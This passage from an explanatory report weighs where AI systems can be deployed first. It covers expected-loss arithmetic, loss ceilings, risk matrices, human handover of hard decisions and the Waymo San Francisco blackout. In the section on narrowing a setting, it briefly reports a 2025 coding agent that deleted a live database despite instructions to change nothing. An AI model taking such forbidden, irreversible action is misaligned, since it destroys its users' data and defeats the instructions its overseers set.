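The scheme is also untested, and whoever adopts it must set the thresholds for "high" and "low". Its rows overlap. An irreversible action that is otherwise harmless, easy to check and closed to attackers misses only one condition for full autonomy, so it qualifies for bounded autonomy. If there is time for review, it also fits the row that requires approval. A developer has to decide which row to apply, and the stricter one is safer for irreversible actions.

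### The developer's cost and everyone else's

When the wedding pictures are gone for good, the storage company bears $200 of the $8,200 loss. On average, a mistaken deletion costs the company $11.90 and costs everyone together $113.50. Longer-lasting backups would save the company $1.26 per mistake and everyone together $71.10. If the backups cost $10 per mistake, a company that counted only its own losses would not buy them, even though each dollar spent would prevent about seven dollars of harm.

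Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *The Trade-Off Every AI Company Will Make*, write from the company's side that early release speeds up learning but "risks harming the brand (and perhaps the customer!)". Their example is Google's Inbox, which suggested replies to emails. Many users liked it even when 70 per cent of the suggestions were useless, because ignoring one took almost no effort. Those users both benefited from the product and bore its mistakes. But a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi may never have ridden in one, so an estimate that counts only harm to the brand and customers could leave out the pedestrian's injury.

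Liability law can make the developer pay for some of that harm. In the European Union, a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not at fault (Schildbach, 2018), though some countries excuse defects that nobody could have detected at the time. American rules vary by state. Liability works only when victims can connect the harm to the system. A pedestrian usually can, but the couple may never learn that a program deleted their pictures.

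Publicity can raise the developer's share of the cost. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis about 14 months after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. If a fatal crash has a 1 per cent chance of ending a programme worth $5 billion, each fatal crash costs the developer an expected $50 million, before any compensation. But this pressure depends more on news coverage than on the amount of harm. It gives a company much more reason to prevent a dramatic accident than a million $2 underpayments, and it can tempt the company to hide what went wrong. A developer should therefore estimate the harm to everyone first and calculate its own share separately.

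### Putting a price on death

To add up the harm to everyone, we have to decide how to count deaths. American agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, which they base on what people will pay to reduce small risks. The U.S. Department of Transportation currently sets it at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Coast Guard cautions its economists that such a figure is not the worth of a specific person's life.

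The main argument for pricing harm is that people tend to overlook harm that has no price. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reported in January that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of two air pollutants. The agency said the estimates were too uncertain. It still counted industry's costs in dollars, and Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer at New York University, argued that this made the health effects easier to ignore. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, told Newsday that abandoning it would "undermine the rationale" for health and safety rules. When an estimate is uncertain, it is better to give a range than to leave the figure out, because a missing figure is usually treated as zero.

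Putting a dollar value on deaths is contested. Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) observes that society "recoils from putting a price on health and life". The law firm adds that the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against priced health benefits. The dollar figure itself also draws objections. It reflects the money people accept for taking small risks themselves, but a pedestrian did not agree to share the road with a driverless car and earns nothing from it. The Department of Transportation also raises the figure as real incomes rise, so it partly measures ability to pay. If a developer calculated a separate figure for each neighbourhood, it would assign a lower value to deaths in poor ones, which is a good reason to use one figure everywhere.

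Pricing deaths can also make a deadly setting look mild. A taxi service that kills one person in every 10 million trips has an expected loss from deaths of $1.42 a trip. A grocery robot that never hurts anyone but spoils a $20 order on one trip in ten has an expected loss of $2 a trip. A developer who compared only these dollar figures would start with the taxis. The Coast Guard tells its economists not to let priced totals alone decide whether a regulation is justified, and the EPA has long assessed the health effects of some hazardous pollutants without pricing them. A developer can include deaths in the expected loss at a standard value and report the expected number of deaths separately, so that a loss ceiling can exclude a setting however low its priced loss per trip.

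## Ranking candidate settings

Once a developer has estimated how often hard decisions arise and how much harm mistakes cause, it can rank the candidate settings by expected harm. The best first choice also depends on how valuable the work is, how much harm people cause when they do it, and whether any single mistake would be too damaging to risk.

### The expected-loss formula

If a system makes 900,000 routine decisions and errs on 0.01 per cent of them, it will make 90 routine errors on average. At $20 each, they cost $1,800. A developer can do the same sum for hard decisions and add the two results. For *N* decisions, of which a share *h* is hard,

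expected loss = *N* × [*h* × *p*(hard) × *c*(hard) + (1 − *h*) × *p*(routine) × *c*(routine)],

where *p* is the chance of error and *c* is the average error cost. With more than two kinds of decision, the developer adds a term for each. The formula holds even if mistakes come in clusters, because clustering makes the loss vary more from year to year without changing its average.

To estimate the expected loss in a setting, the developer has to multiply the number of mistakes by the cost per mistake for each kind of decision, then add the results. Suppose 1,000 of a million decisions are hard, and the system errs on 5 per cent of them, at $100,000 a mistake. On the other 999,000, it errs 0.01 per cent of the time, at $1,000 a mistake. The expected loss is $5.1 million. Multiplying the total number of mistakes (about 150) by the average amount at stake in a decision (about $1,100) would give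 $165,000. That is too low by a factor of 31, because a third of the mistakes fall on the 0.1 per cent of decisions where the most is at stake.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* splits the loss differently, into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm. This helps a developer decide whether to improve the system or the checks around it, but the paper's worked example shows how easy it is to get the inputs wrong. It equates Knight Capital's $440 million loss in 2012 with the chance of failure × 0.9 × a maximum exposure of $500 million, and infers that the software release had a 98 per cent chance of failing. But $440 million is the loss from one failure, not the average loss over all releases. A firm could lose that much in one failure even if only one in 1,000 of its releases failed, and its expected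 loss would then be about $440,000 per release.

### Demand rates in industrial safety

Industrial engineers use a similar calculation under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. They call an event that requires a safety system to act a *demand*. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises too high once every five years, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in 100. The tank will then overpressurise unchecked about once every 500 years. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces an explanation from the standard's publisher, gives the general rule:

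hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand.

A hard decision corresponds to a demand, and *p*(hard) to the probability of failing on it. Engineers also work backwards from the accident rate they can accept to the failure probability they can allow. If the tank's owner will accept one such event in 10,000 years, the shutdown can fail on at most one demand in 2,000. A developer that will accept ten mistakes on hard decisions a year can use a system that errs on 1 per cent of them in a setting with 1,000 hard decisions a year. In a setting with 100,000, the error rate can be no higher than 0.01 per cent.

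The rule covers only half of the expected-loss formula. The shutdown can cause harm only when a demand arrives, whereas an AI system acts all the time and can also err on routine decisions. The rule also requires the cause of the demand to be adequately independent of the safety system, but a driverless car that takes a wet bend too fast has created the hard decision it must then handle. NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, interpret a demand as "a predefined process state or event", which excludes kinds of hard decision that nobody has seen yet.

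IEC 61508 has four grades of reliability. For safety systems that face no more than about one demand a year, the lowest grade allows a failure on up to one demand in ten. A system that errs on 5 per cent of hard decisions could therefore qualify only if it faced them that rarely. Busier systems have to meet hourly limits, and the lowest grade allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A system that made 150 dangerous mistakes a year, or one every 58 hours, would exceed that limit by a factor of about 1,700.

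The probability in IEC 61508 also differs from an AI system's error rate. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on software reliability, points out that the standard defines the average probability of failure on demand as the share of time a safety system is unavailable. Software that is always running but often wrong could therefore have a failure probability of zero. A developer can borrow the multiplication from IEC 61508 but shouldn't use an AI system's error rate to claim one of the standard's grades.

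### Four settings compared

Suppose a developer is considering four settings, each with a million decisions a year. In all of them the system errs on 5 per cent of hard decisions and 0.01 per cent of routine ones. The settings differ in whether hard decisions are rare (0.1 per cent of the total) or frequent (10 per cent), and in whether mistakes are cheap ($20 each) or costly ($50,000 each).

| Setting | Mistakes on hard decisions | Routine errors | Expected loss |
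|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, cheap | 50 | 100 | $3,000 |
| Frequent, cheap | 5,000 | 90 | $102,000 |
| Rare, costly | 50 | 100 | $7.5 million |
| Frequent, costly | 5,000 | 90 | $254.5 million |

Where hard decisions are rare, two-thirds of the mistakes occur on routine decisions. The system is 500 times more likely to make a mistake on a hard decision, but it makes 999 routine decisions for every hard one. With these error rates, mistakes on routine decisions outnumber mistakes on hard ones whenever fewer than about one decision in 500 is hard. In the setting where hard decisions are rare and mistakes are costly, eliminating every mistake on hard decisions, such as by handing them all to people, would save $2.5 million and leave a loss of $5 million. Cutting the error rate on routine decisions to 0.001 per cent would save $4.5 million. A developer that chooses a setting because hard decisions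 are rare there should therefore devote much of its testing to routine decisions.

The setting where hard decisions are rare but mistakes are expensive has 74 times the expected loss of the one where hard decisions are common but mistakes are cheap. Changing the system's error rates can't reverse this order if the rates are the same in both settings. Hard decisions are 100 times as frequent in the cheap setting, so it can have at most 100 times as many mistakes, but each mistake in the expensive setting costs 2,500 times as much. Errors in the estimated rates of hard decisions can't reverse the order either. Even if every decision in the cheap setting were hard and none in the expensive setting were, the expected loss would be $1 million in the cheap setting and $5 million in the expensive one.

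The ranking depends mainly on the cost of a mistake. The two settings swap places if that cost falls below $679 in the rare, costly setting or rises above about $1,470 in the frequent, cheap one. Smaller changes to both costs can also reverse the order. If better backups cut the $50,000 to $2,000, and customers lose $60 per mistake instead of $20, the losses become about $300,000 in the rare setting and $305,000 in the frequent one. A developer should treat settings this close as tied, since its estimates will seldom be accurate to within 2 per cent.

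The number of decisions can also reverse the ranking. If the setting with frequent hard decisions and cheap mistakes handled 100 million decisions a year, and the setting with rare hard decisions and costly mistakes still handled a million, mistakes would cost $10.2 million a year in the first and $7.5 million in the second. Developers should therefore compare settings at the pilot's size when choosing where to run a pilot, and at full volume when planning a full release.

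### Benefits, and the harm people already do

The setting with the lowest expected loss might also be one where automation achieves very little. A system that never acts has no expected loss at all. To account for this, a developer can calculate

net benefit = savings + expected loss when people do the work − expected loss when the system does it.

*Savings* here means the value of faster or cheaper work, minus the cost of the system. The other two terms matter because replacing people removes their mistakes and adds the system's.

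Suppose automation saves $1 per decision in each of the four settings. People now err on 0.05 per cent of decisions in settings where hard decisions are rare and 0.2 per cent where they are frequent.

| Setting | Expected loss with people | Expected loss with the system | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, cheap | $10,000 | $3,000 | $1.01 million |
| Frequent, cheap | $40,000 | $102,000 | $0.94 million |
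| Rare, costly | $25 million | $7.5 million | $18.5 million |
| Frequent, costly | $100 million | $254.5 million | −$153.5 million |

The rare, costly setting moves from third place to first, because people already cause $25 million of harm there and the system would prevent most of it. This is the best argument for starting somewhere dangerous. If the figures are right, a developer that begins with the rare, cheap setting fails to prevent $17.5 million of harm a year.

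But the argument depends on accurately estimating a very low error rate. If the system's routine error rate is 0.045 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, it does as much harm as the people it replaces. To rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs about 6,700 routine trials without a single error, and a system with a true rate of 0.01 per cent would pass that test only about half the time. In the setting where hard decisions are rare and mistakes cost little, the same misjudgement would add about $7,000 to the loss, so a developer that doesn't yet trust its estimates has a good reason to start there.

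The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the setting where hard decisions are frequent and mistakes are cheap, the developer or its client saves $1 million, while the people affected by mistakes lose an extra $62,000. The savings could easily cover compensation, but the formula counts the setting as beneficial whether or not anyone pays it.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) gives a break-even rule for choosing between an AI agent and a chat assistant, and it works equally well for an agent and a person. The agent can be less reliable than the alternative by up to

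saving per task ÷ cost of a failure.

If an agent saves $2 a task and a failure costs $20, it can fail 10 percentage points more often and still be worth using. If a failure costs $50,000, it can fail only 0.004 points more often. The paper also concludes that a few tasks where failure is very costly "favor earlier agency", meaning an earlier switch to agents. That holds only if the agent is more reliable but slower or more expensive, so that avoiding costly failures justifies the extra expense. More often a developer offers a cheaper system whose reliability is in doubt, and such tasks are then a reason to wait.

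Some settings also offer a safe action for cases the system can't interpret. A bank can usually hold a payment for an hour, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway has no equally safe default. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, model work as a set of situations, each with its own probability and payoff. They speculate that machines will handle the most common situations, where people have learned the best action, and the rarest, where nobody has learned it and a default is the best option available. People would handle those in between. If this is right, a setting full of rare and puzzling cases may still suit automation, provided the default does little harm and the system can recognise when to use it.

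### Loss ceilings

A thousand small harms and one large harm have the same expected loss if they add up to the same amount. Suppose the rare, costly setting has two versions, each with 150 mistakes a year. In the first, every mistake costs $50,000. In the second, each mistake has a 1 in 150 chance of costing $7.5 million and otherwise costs nothing. Both have an expected loss of $7.5 million a year. The first will lose close to that every year, while the second will lose nothing in about 37 years out of 100 and $15 million or more in about 26.

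A loss ceiling rules out settings based only on the worst harm a mistake could cause. With a ceiling of $1 million per mistake, the developer would keep the first version and reject the second, no matter how rare its $7.5 million mistakes were. The developer would then rank the remaining settings by expected loss or net benefit.

One reason to have a ceiling is that some losses can put a company out of business, as Knight Capital's nearly did. Another is that developers are usually least certain about the rarest harms. If a $50 million mistake happens once in a million decisions, it adds $50 million to the expected loss over a million decisions. If it happens once in ten million, it adds $5 million. A developer with a few thousand trials cannot tell the two rates apart. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), a paper on letting AI agents work with company data, notes that benefits build up gradually,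 while the harm from failure is sudden and hard to reverse. As a result, people who evaluate automation tend to look at the worst outcome instead of the expected one.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of insuring AI agents, shows that having many users doesn't make the average loss more predictable if one fault affects them all. Suppose customers lose an average of $100 each in a normal year, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a bad update reaches everyone and raises the average to $10,000. The expected loss is $199 per customer, and the standard deviation of the average loss is about $985 whether the developer has a thousand customers or a million.

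Xu and colleagues include extreme losses in the price of insurance. Their premium is the sum of the expected loss, a margin, and a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. In the example with 150 mistakes, that average is about $8.8 million a year for the steady version and $26 million for the version with rare $7.5 million mistakes. If the charge is a tenth of that average and there is no other margin, the premium is $8.4 million for the steady version and $10.1 million for the other. This approach avoids a sharp cut-off, but the developer still has to estimate the worst cases, and insurers have almost no record of claims against AI agents. Xu and colleagues had to test their prices on simulated customers. A premium also only moves a loss to someone else, as they point out, whereas a limit on what the system may do can prevent it.

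Dayos, a company that automates office work, applied something close to a loss ceiling within a single setting, internal IT requests. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, Dayos scored every type of request before deploying an agent, based on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now resolves about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though the employee who made the request confirms the fix. It diagnoses another 30 per cent, but an engineer must approve any action. It may not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and software releases.

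None of the three questions concerns how often the agent errs, so a good record on security changes wouldn't by itself have moved them out of the forbidden group. Dayos says it will reconsider some of them as safeguards improve. The case shows that a company can put such a rule into practice, and Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. But IMDA gives no error rates for judging whether Dayos put tasks in the right groups.

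If a developer applies the ceiling to every harm it can imagine, almost no setting will pass, because even a refund program might bankrupt a customer. The ceiling therefore has to apply to the worst harm that the system's permissions and surroundings realistically allow. A ceiling can also keep out systems that are safer than what they would replace. For example, a ceiling that excludes any chance of a death would keep driverless cars off the road even if they killed far fewer people than human drivers do. This is a strong objection when good evidence shows that the system is safer, but a developer choosing a first deployment has little such evidence and can usually start elsewhere while collecting it.

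The ceiling and expected loss often lead to the same choice. With a ceiling of $10,000 per mistake, a developer would reject both costly settings in the four-setting example and start with the rare, cheap one, which also has the lowest expected loss. They lead to different choices when most mistakes in a costly setting are minor. If 99 in 100 mistakes in the rare, costly setting cost $150 and the other costs $50,000, the expected loss is about $97,000, slightly less than in the frequent, cheap setting. A developer using expected loss alone would then prefer the rare, costly setting to the frequent, cheap one, for a gain of less than $5,000 a year. With the ceiling, the developer would give up that gain to avoid the $50,000 mistakes.

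### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip the arithmetic and use a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell is coloured, usually green for acceptable, yellow for "reduce if possible" and red for unacceptable. The UK Ministry of Defence uses risk matrices, and its *Safety Risk Matrices* explains that they direct senior managers to the most significant issues without swamping them with detail. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that part of their appeal is that they need little data.

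A simple matrix would colour both the frequent, cheap setting and the rare, costly setting yellow, although the second has 74 times the expected loss of the first. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this poor resolution and calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The colours are also a bad guide to spending, because a $100,000 safeguard that halved the expected loss would save $51,000 in the first setting and $3.75 million in the second.

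Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, had two further objections. People can't categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. If a mistake usually costs nothing but costs $1 million one time in 100, one assessor may call it minor and another catastrophic. And a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. This happens most when frequent mistakes tend to be cheap and rare ones costly, which is common among candidate settings for AI. Take a two-by-two matrix that divides likelihood at 50 per cent a year and cost at $500,000:

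| Setting | Chance of a mistake in a year | Cost | Expected loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $100,000 | $65,000 | Yellow |
| B | 40% | $350,000 | $140,000 | Green |
| C | 10% | $650,000 | $65,000 | Yellow |

The matrix makes B look safest, although B's expected loss is more than twice that of either of the other settings. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this, where a developer choosing at random would do better on average.

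Redrawing the grid can't entirely solve the problem, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. A 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million, a 20 per cent chance of losing $500,000 and a 50 per cent chance of losing $200,000 all have the same expected loss. On a chart, such points form a curve that slopes downwards, but the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve must cut through cells. (Dhar's map avoids this difficulty by using a sloping line, but the MIT matrix of ambiguity and risk does not.)

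Cox therefore asked only for basic consistency. Every red risk should be larger than every green one, a small increase in risk shouldn't turn green straight to red, and risks of equal size should share a colour at the extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions, with the bottom row and left column green, the top right corner red and the rest yellow. According to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, most papers in one review of the field contained inconsistently coloured matrices.

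Even the consistent colouring can give a smaller expected loss a higher risk rating. If it divides likelihood (0 to 100 per cent) and cost ($0 to $1 million) into equal thirds, a 35 per cent chance of losing $350,000 is yellow, with an expected loss of $122,500, while a 30 per cent chance of losing $950,000 is green, with an expected loss of $285,000.

Talbot, a risk practitioner, defends matrices by objecting that Cox tested ones with poorly defined categories. Better definitions would make two assessors more likely to agree, but they wouldn't change the geometry. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each category covers, say, ten times the range of the one before, and this helps a good deal. If a developer scores 100 to 1,000 mistakes as 2 and 1,000 to 10,000 as 3, and scores the cost per mistake the same way ($10 to $100 is 1, $10,000 to $100,000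 is 4), the scores for the four settings add up to 3, 4, 6 and 7, which is the right order. But two settings with the same score can still differ in total cost by a factor of almost 100, so the developer can't rely on the scores to rank close cases.

Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, accept that conventional matrices have serious problems and propose a repaired version for weather forecasters. Suppose a warning requires at least a 10 per cent chance of rain in some category. One forecast gives a 9 per cent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and another gives an 11 per cent chance of moderate rain and none of anything worse. A conventional matrix produces a warning only for the second. Taggart and Wilke use the chance of *at least* moderate rain, which is 27 per cent in the first forecast and 11 per cent in the second, then the chance of at least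 severe rain, and so on. Each chance corresponds to a warning level, and the forecaster issues the highest. They also provide a way to score forecasters that rewards honest probabilities.

A developer could do the same by estimating the chance that a setting produces a mistake costing at least $1,000, at least $100,000 and at least $10 million in its first year. This takes more thought than assigning a colour in a matrix, but it provides most of what the developer needs to estimate expected loss, and the $10 million estimate shows which settings a loss ceiling might exclude. If there are dozens of candidates, a logarithmic matrix is a reasonable way to discard the obviously bad ones. For the few that remain, the developer should apply the ceiling and then calculate the net benefit, since both steps require little more than the estimates it has already made.

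## Limiting the setting and handing over hard cases

A developer can reduce the expected loss in a setting by handing some work to people and limiting the system's powers. Suppose a few recognisable kinds of work in the frequent, costly setting contain 90 per cent of the hard decisions but only 10 per cent of the routine ones. If the developer leaves that work to people, the system keeps 820,000 of its million decisions, and its expected loss falls from $254.5 million to about $29 million. If the developer also limits the system's powers so that a mistake costs $5,000 instead of $50,000, the loss falls to about $2.9 million. This is less than the loss in the rare, costly setting without limits, so a developer should rank settings with their limits in place.

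### Tools for narrowing a setting

| Tool | Example | What it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | A driverless taxi runs only on mapped streets in dry weather | Hard-decision rate |
| List of excluded cases | A refund program leaves all voucher claims to clerks | Hard-decision rate |
| Cap on speed or money | A delivery robot stays below 10 miles an hour | Error cost |
| Restricted permissions | A storage program can hide folders but not delete them | Error cost |
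| Safe stop | A car pulls over when it can't interpret the road | Error cost, by replacing a possible crash with a delay |
| Handover | A program sends a puzzling claim to a clerk | Number of hard decisions the system makes alone |

Some measures reduce both how often hard decisions arise and how much harm mistakes do. Slowing a car from 40 to 20 miles an hour cuts its crash energy by three-quarters and gives its software more time to interpret sensor data, so some hard decisions become routine. Excluding cases reduces the harm from mistakes if the developer excludes the high-stakes ones, as Dayos did when it kept its IT agent away from security changes.

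A cap on each action doesn't limit the total loss. A refund program capped at $50 a claim can still lose $500,000 if a fault makes it approve 10,000 false claims overnight, so it also needs a daily limit. Trading firms limit their programs' orders for the same reason. Restricting a program's permissions is more dependable than giving it instructions. The coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 had been instructed to change nothing, but its permissions allowed the deletion.

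An operational design domain works only if someone notices when conditions have moved outside it. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm in November 2026, but only after several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic. If a car can't tell a flood from a puddle, a rule against driving through floods helps little unless the company watches the weather and calls the car back in time.

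Regulators can impose limits too. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the state's motor vehicle department can restrict where, in what weather and how fast a company's cars drive, as well as the size of its fleet. Limits on location and weather mainly make hard decisions less frequent, and a speed limit makes mistakes less harmful. A smaller fleet changes neither, but it makes fewer decisions in total and has fewer cars that can fail at once. The department has since barred Waymo from freeways after its cars drove into construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The new rules also let local emergency officials close an area temporarily, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

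### When handover pays

A developer can exclude only the hard decisions it can describe in advance. The system has to detect the others as they arise and pass them to a person. In the four-setting example, suppose the system detects 80 per cent of its hard decisions and a person settles each of those correctly for $5.

| Setting | Decisions handed over | Cost of handover | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
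| Rare, cheap | 800 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Frequent, cheap | 80,000 | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Rare, costly | 800 | $4,000 | $2 million |
| Frequent, costly | 80,000 | $400,000 | $200 million |

Handing a hard decision to a person saves money when the system's chance of error multiplied by the cost of an error is more than the cost of the person. If the system has a 5 per cent chance of error and the person costs $5 per decision, mistakes have to cost more than $100 each. The rate of hard decisions affects how much the developer gains or loses by handing them over, but not whether doing so saves money. In the setting where hard decisions are frequent and mistakes cost little, it would be better to let the system make the extra 4,000 mistakes and compensate everyone affected. This would cost $80,000, compared with $400,000 for handing the decisions over.

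A cautious system will also hand over some routine decisions. If it flags 1 per cent of them in the rare, cheap setting, people have to settle about 10,000 more decisions at a cost of $50,000, when the whole expected loss there was only $3,000. In the rare, costly setting, the same false alarms pay for themselves, because a 0.01 per cent chance of a $50,000 mistake is an expected loss of $5, the same as the cost of having a person settle the decision.

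The assumption that people make no mistakes matters most where hard decisions are frequent and mistakes are costly. If helpers make no mistakes, handing over hard cases turns this setting from the worst of the four into the best, with a net benefit of about $46 million a year. But people in this setting currently get 0.2 per cent of all decisions wrong, which is 2 per cent of the hard ones if all the mistakes fall there. Helpers with that error rate would make 1,600 mistakes and turn the net benefit into a loss of about $34 million a year. Handover breaks even when helpers get about 1.2 per cent of hard decisions wrong, so a developer should measure its helpers' accuracy before relying on them.

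### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes a car also asks a remote helper to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

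Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to depots because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and helpers fell behind. Cars wait until a helper answers, so some stayed stopped at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall cars.

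Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so some press and city accounts were wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo added that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

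*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effect on emergency services. At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who called Waymo about that car was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the city first told driverless-car companies to avoid the area.

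Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks it missed many more. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which cancelled rides but didn't move the cars that were already stuck.

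The fire department also had 58 per cent more calls than usual over those 24 hours, so the power cut made stuck cars more common when each one could do more harm. A developer who multiplied the usual number of long stops by the usual harm from each would have greatly underestimated the damage.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages, but the company hadn't adapted them to its larger fleet. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Both explanations fit the evening's backlog, but they don't explain why a car was in the way at the substation more than two and a half hours before requests surged.

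Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when cars' requests for help at dark traffic lights suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at these lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

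This should prevent the same backlog, but the cars now decide alone at junctions where they used to ask a helper. Whether that makes them less safe depends on how often the helper's answer prevented a mistake, and Waymo keeps that private along with its other help rates. The fix also works only for blackouts, so it would not free cars stranded in heavy traffic. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that this happened to dozens of Waymos after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power.

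### Seventy helpers for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote helpers on duty worldwide at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If each request takes a helper one minute, 70 helpers can answer 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per vehicle, and the queue grows if requests arrive faster than that.

The calculation assumes that every car is on the road and that any helper can answer any request and works without breaks. Waymo certifies helpers for particular kinds of request, and the 70 include the team that deals with crashes and emergency services, so the limit could be lower. It could also be higher, because Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the average wait for an answer was "a matter of seconds". At 20 seconds of work per request, the limit would be 4.2 requests per vehicle-hour. The calculation also can't be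 used to work out what happened in December, when the fleet was smaller. SFCTA reported that, at a hearing in March, Waymo declined to tell city supervisors its ratio of helpers to cars.

Seventy helpers may be plenty for average demand, but a busy hour can still create a serious backlog. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour, so if each request takes a minute, the helpers could keep up with one every 5.7 miles. Suppose the cars make 0.5 requests per vehicle-hour for 23 hours of the day and 2 for the remaining hour. The daily average is 0.56, well under the 1.4 that the helpers can handle. During the busy hour, 6,000 requests arrive and the helpers answer 4,200. By the end, 1,800 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait about 26 minutes. After demand returns to normal, the helpers need another 40 minutes to clear the queue.

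A local emergency can cause such a peak even if most of the fleet is elsewhere. If all 829 cars had been in the blackout area at once and no other car had needed help, 70 helpers could have answered each car about five times an hour. A car that reached a dark signal every two minutes and requested confirmation at one in five would have needed six answers an hour. A developer therefore has to estimate the rate of hard decisions in the worst hour as well as the average rate, and allow for events that cause many copies of the system to request help with the same problem.

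The operator can then hire more helpers, reduce the number of requests or run fewer cars. At 2 requests per vehicle-hour, a fleet of 3,000 needs 100 helpers, while 70 helpers can support 2,100 cars. Zoox wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its helpers are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This is a sensible safeguard against a gradual rise in demand, but it does less in a sudden emergency, because cars that are already stuck may need a helper before they can leave.

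The order in which helpers answer also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stalled Waymos were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that sorting requests poorly could make delays much worse than a shortage of helpers alone would. If one car is blocking five, answering it first frees all six, but a system that treats every car separately may leave it until last. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a way to prioritise operational problems.

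San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, also favour extra permit conditions for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The capacity calculation supports these proposals, because several hundred cars waiting for help can close a district where ten would only be a nuisance, even if each car is as safe as before.

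### Where handover fails

Handover doesn't prevent mistakes on hard decisions that the system classifies as routine. In the rare, costly setting, 200 of the 1,000 hard decisions go unrecognised, and at a 5 per cent error rate they produce 10 mistakes costing $500,000. The true figure is probably higher, because the system may also be more likely to err on hard decisions it fails to recognise. If it errs on 1.25 per cent of the hard decisions it recognises and 20 per cent of those it doesn't, its average error rate on hard decisions is still 5 per cent, but handover prevents only $500,000 of harm instead of $2 million. To predict the benefit of handover, a developer needs separate error rates for the hard decisions the system flags and those it doesn't.

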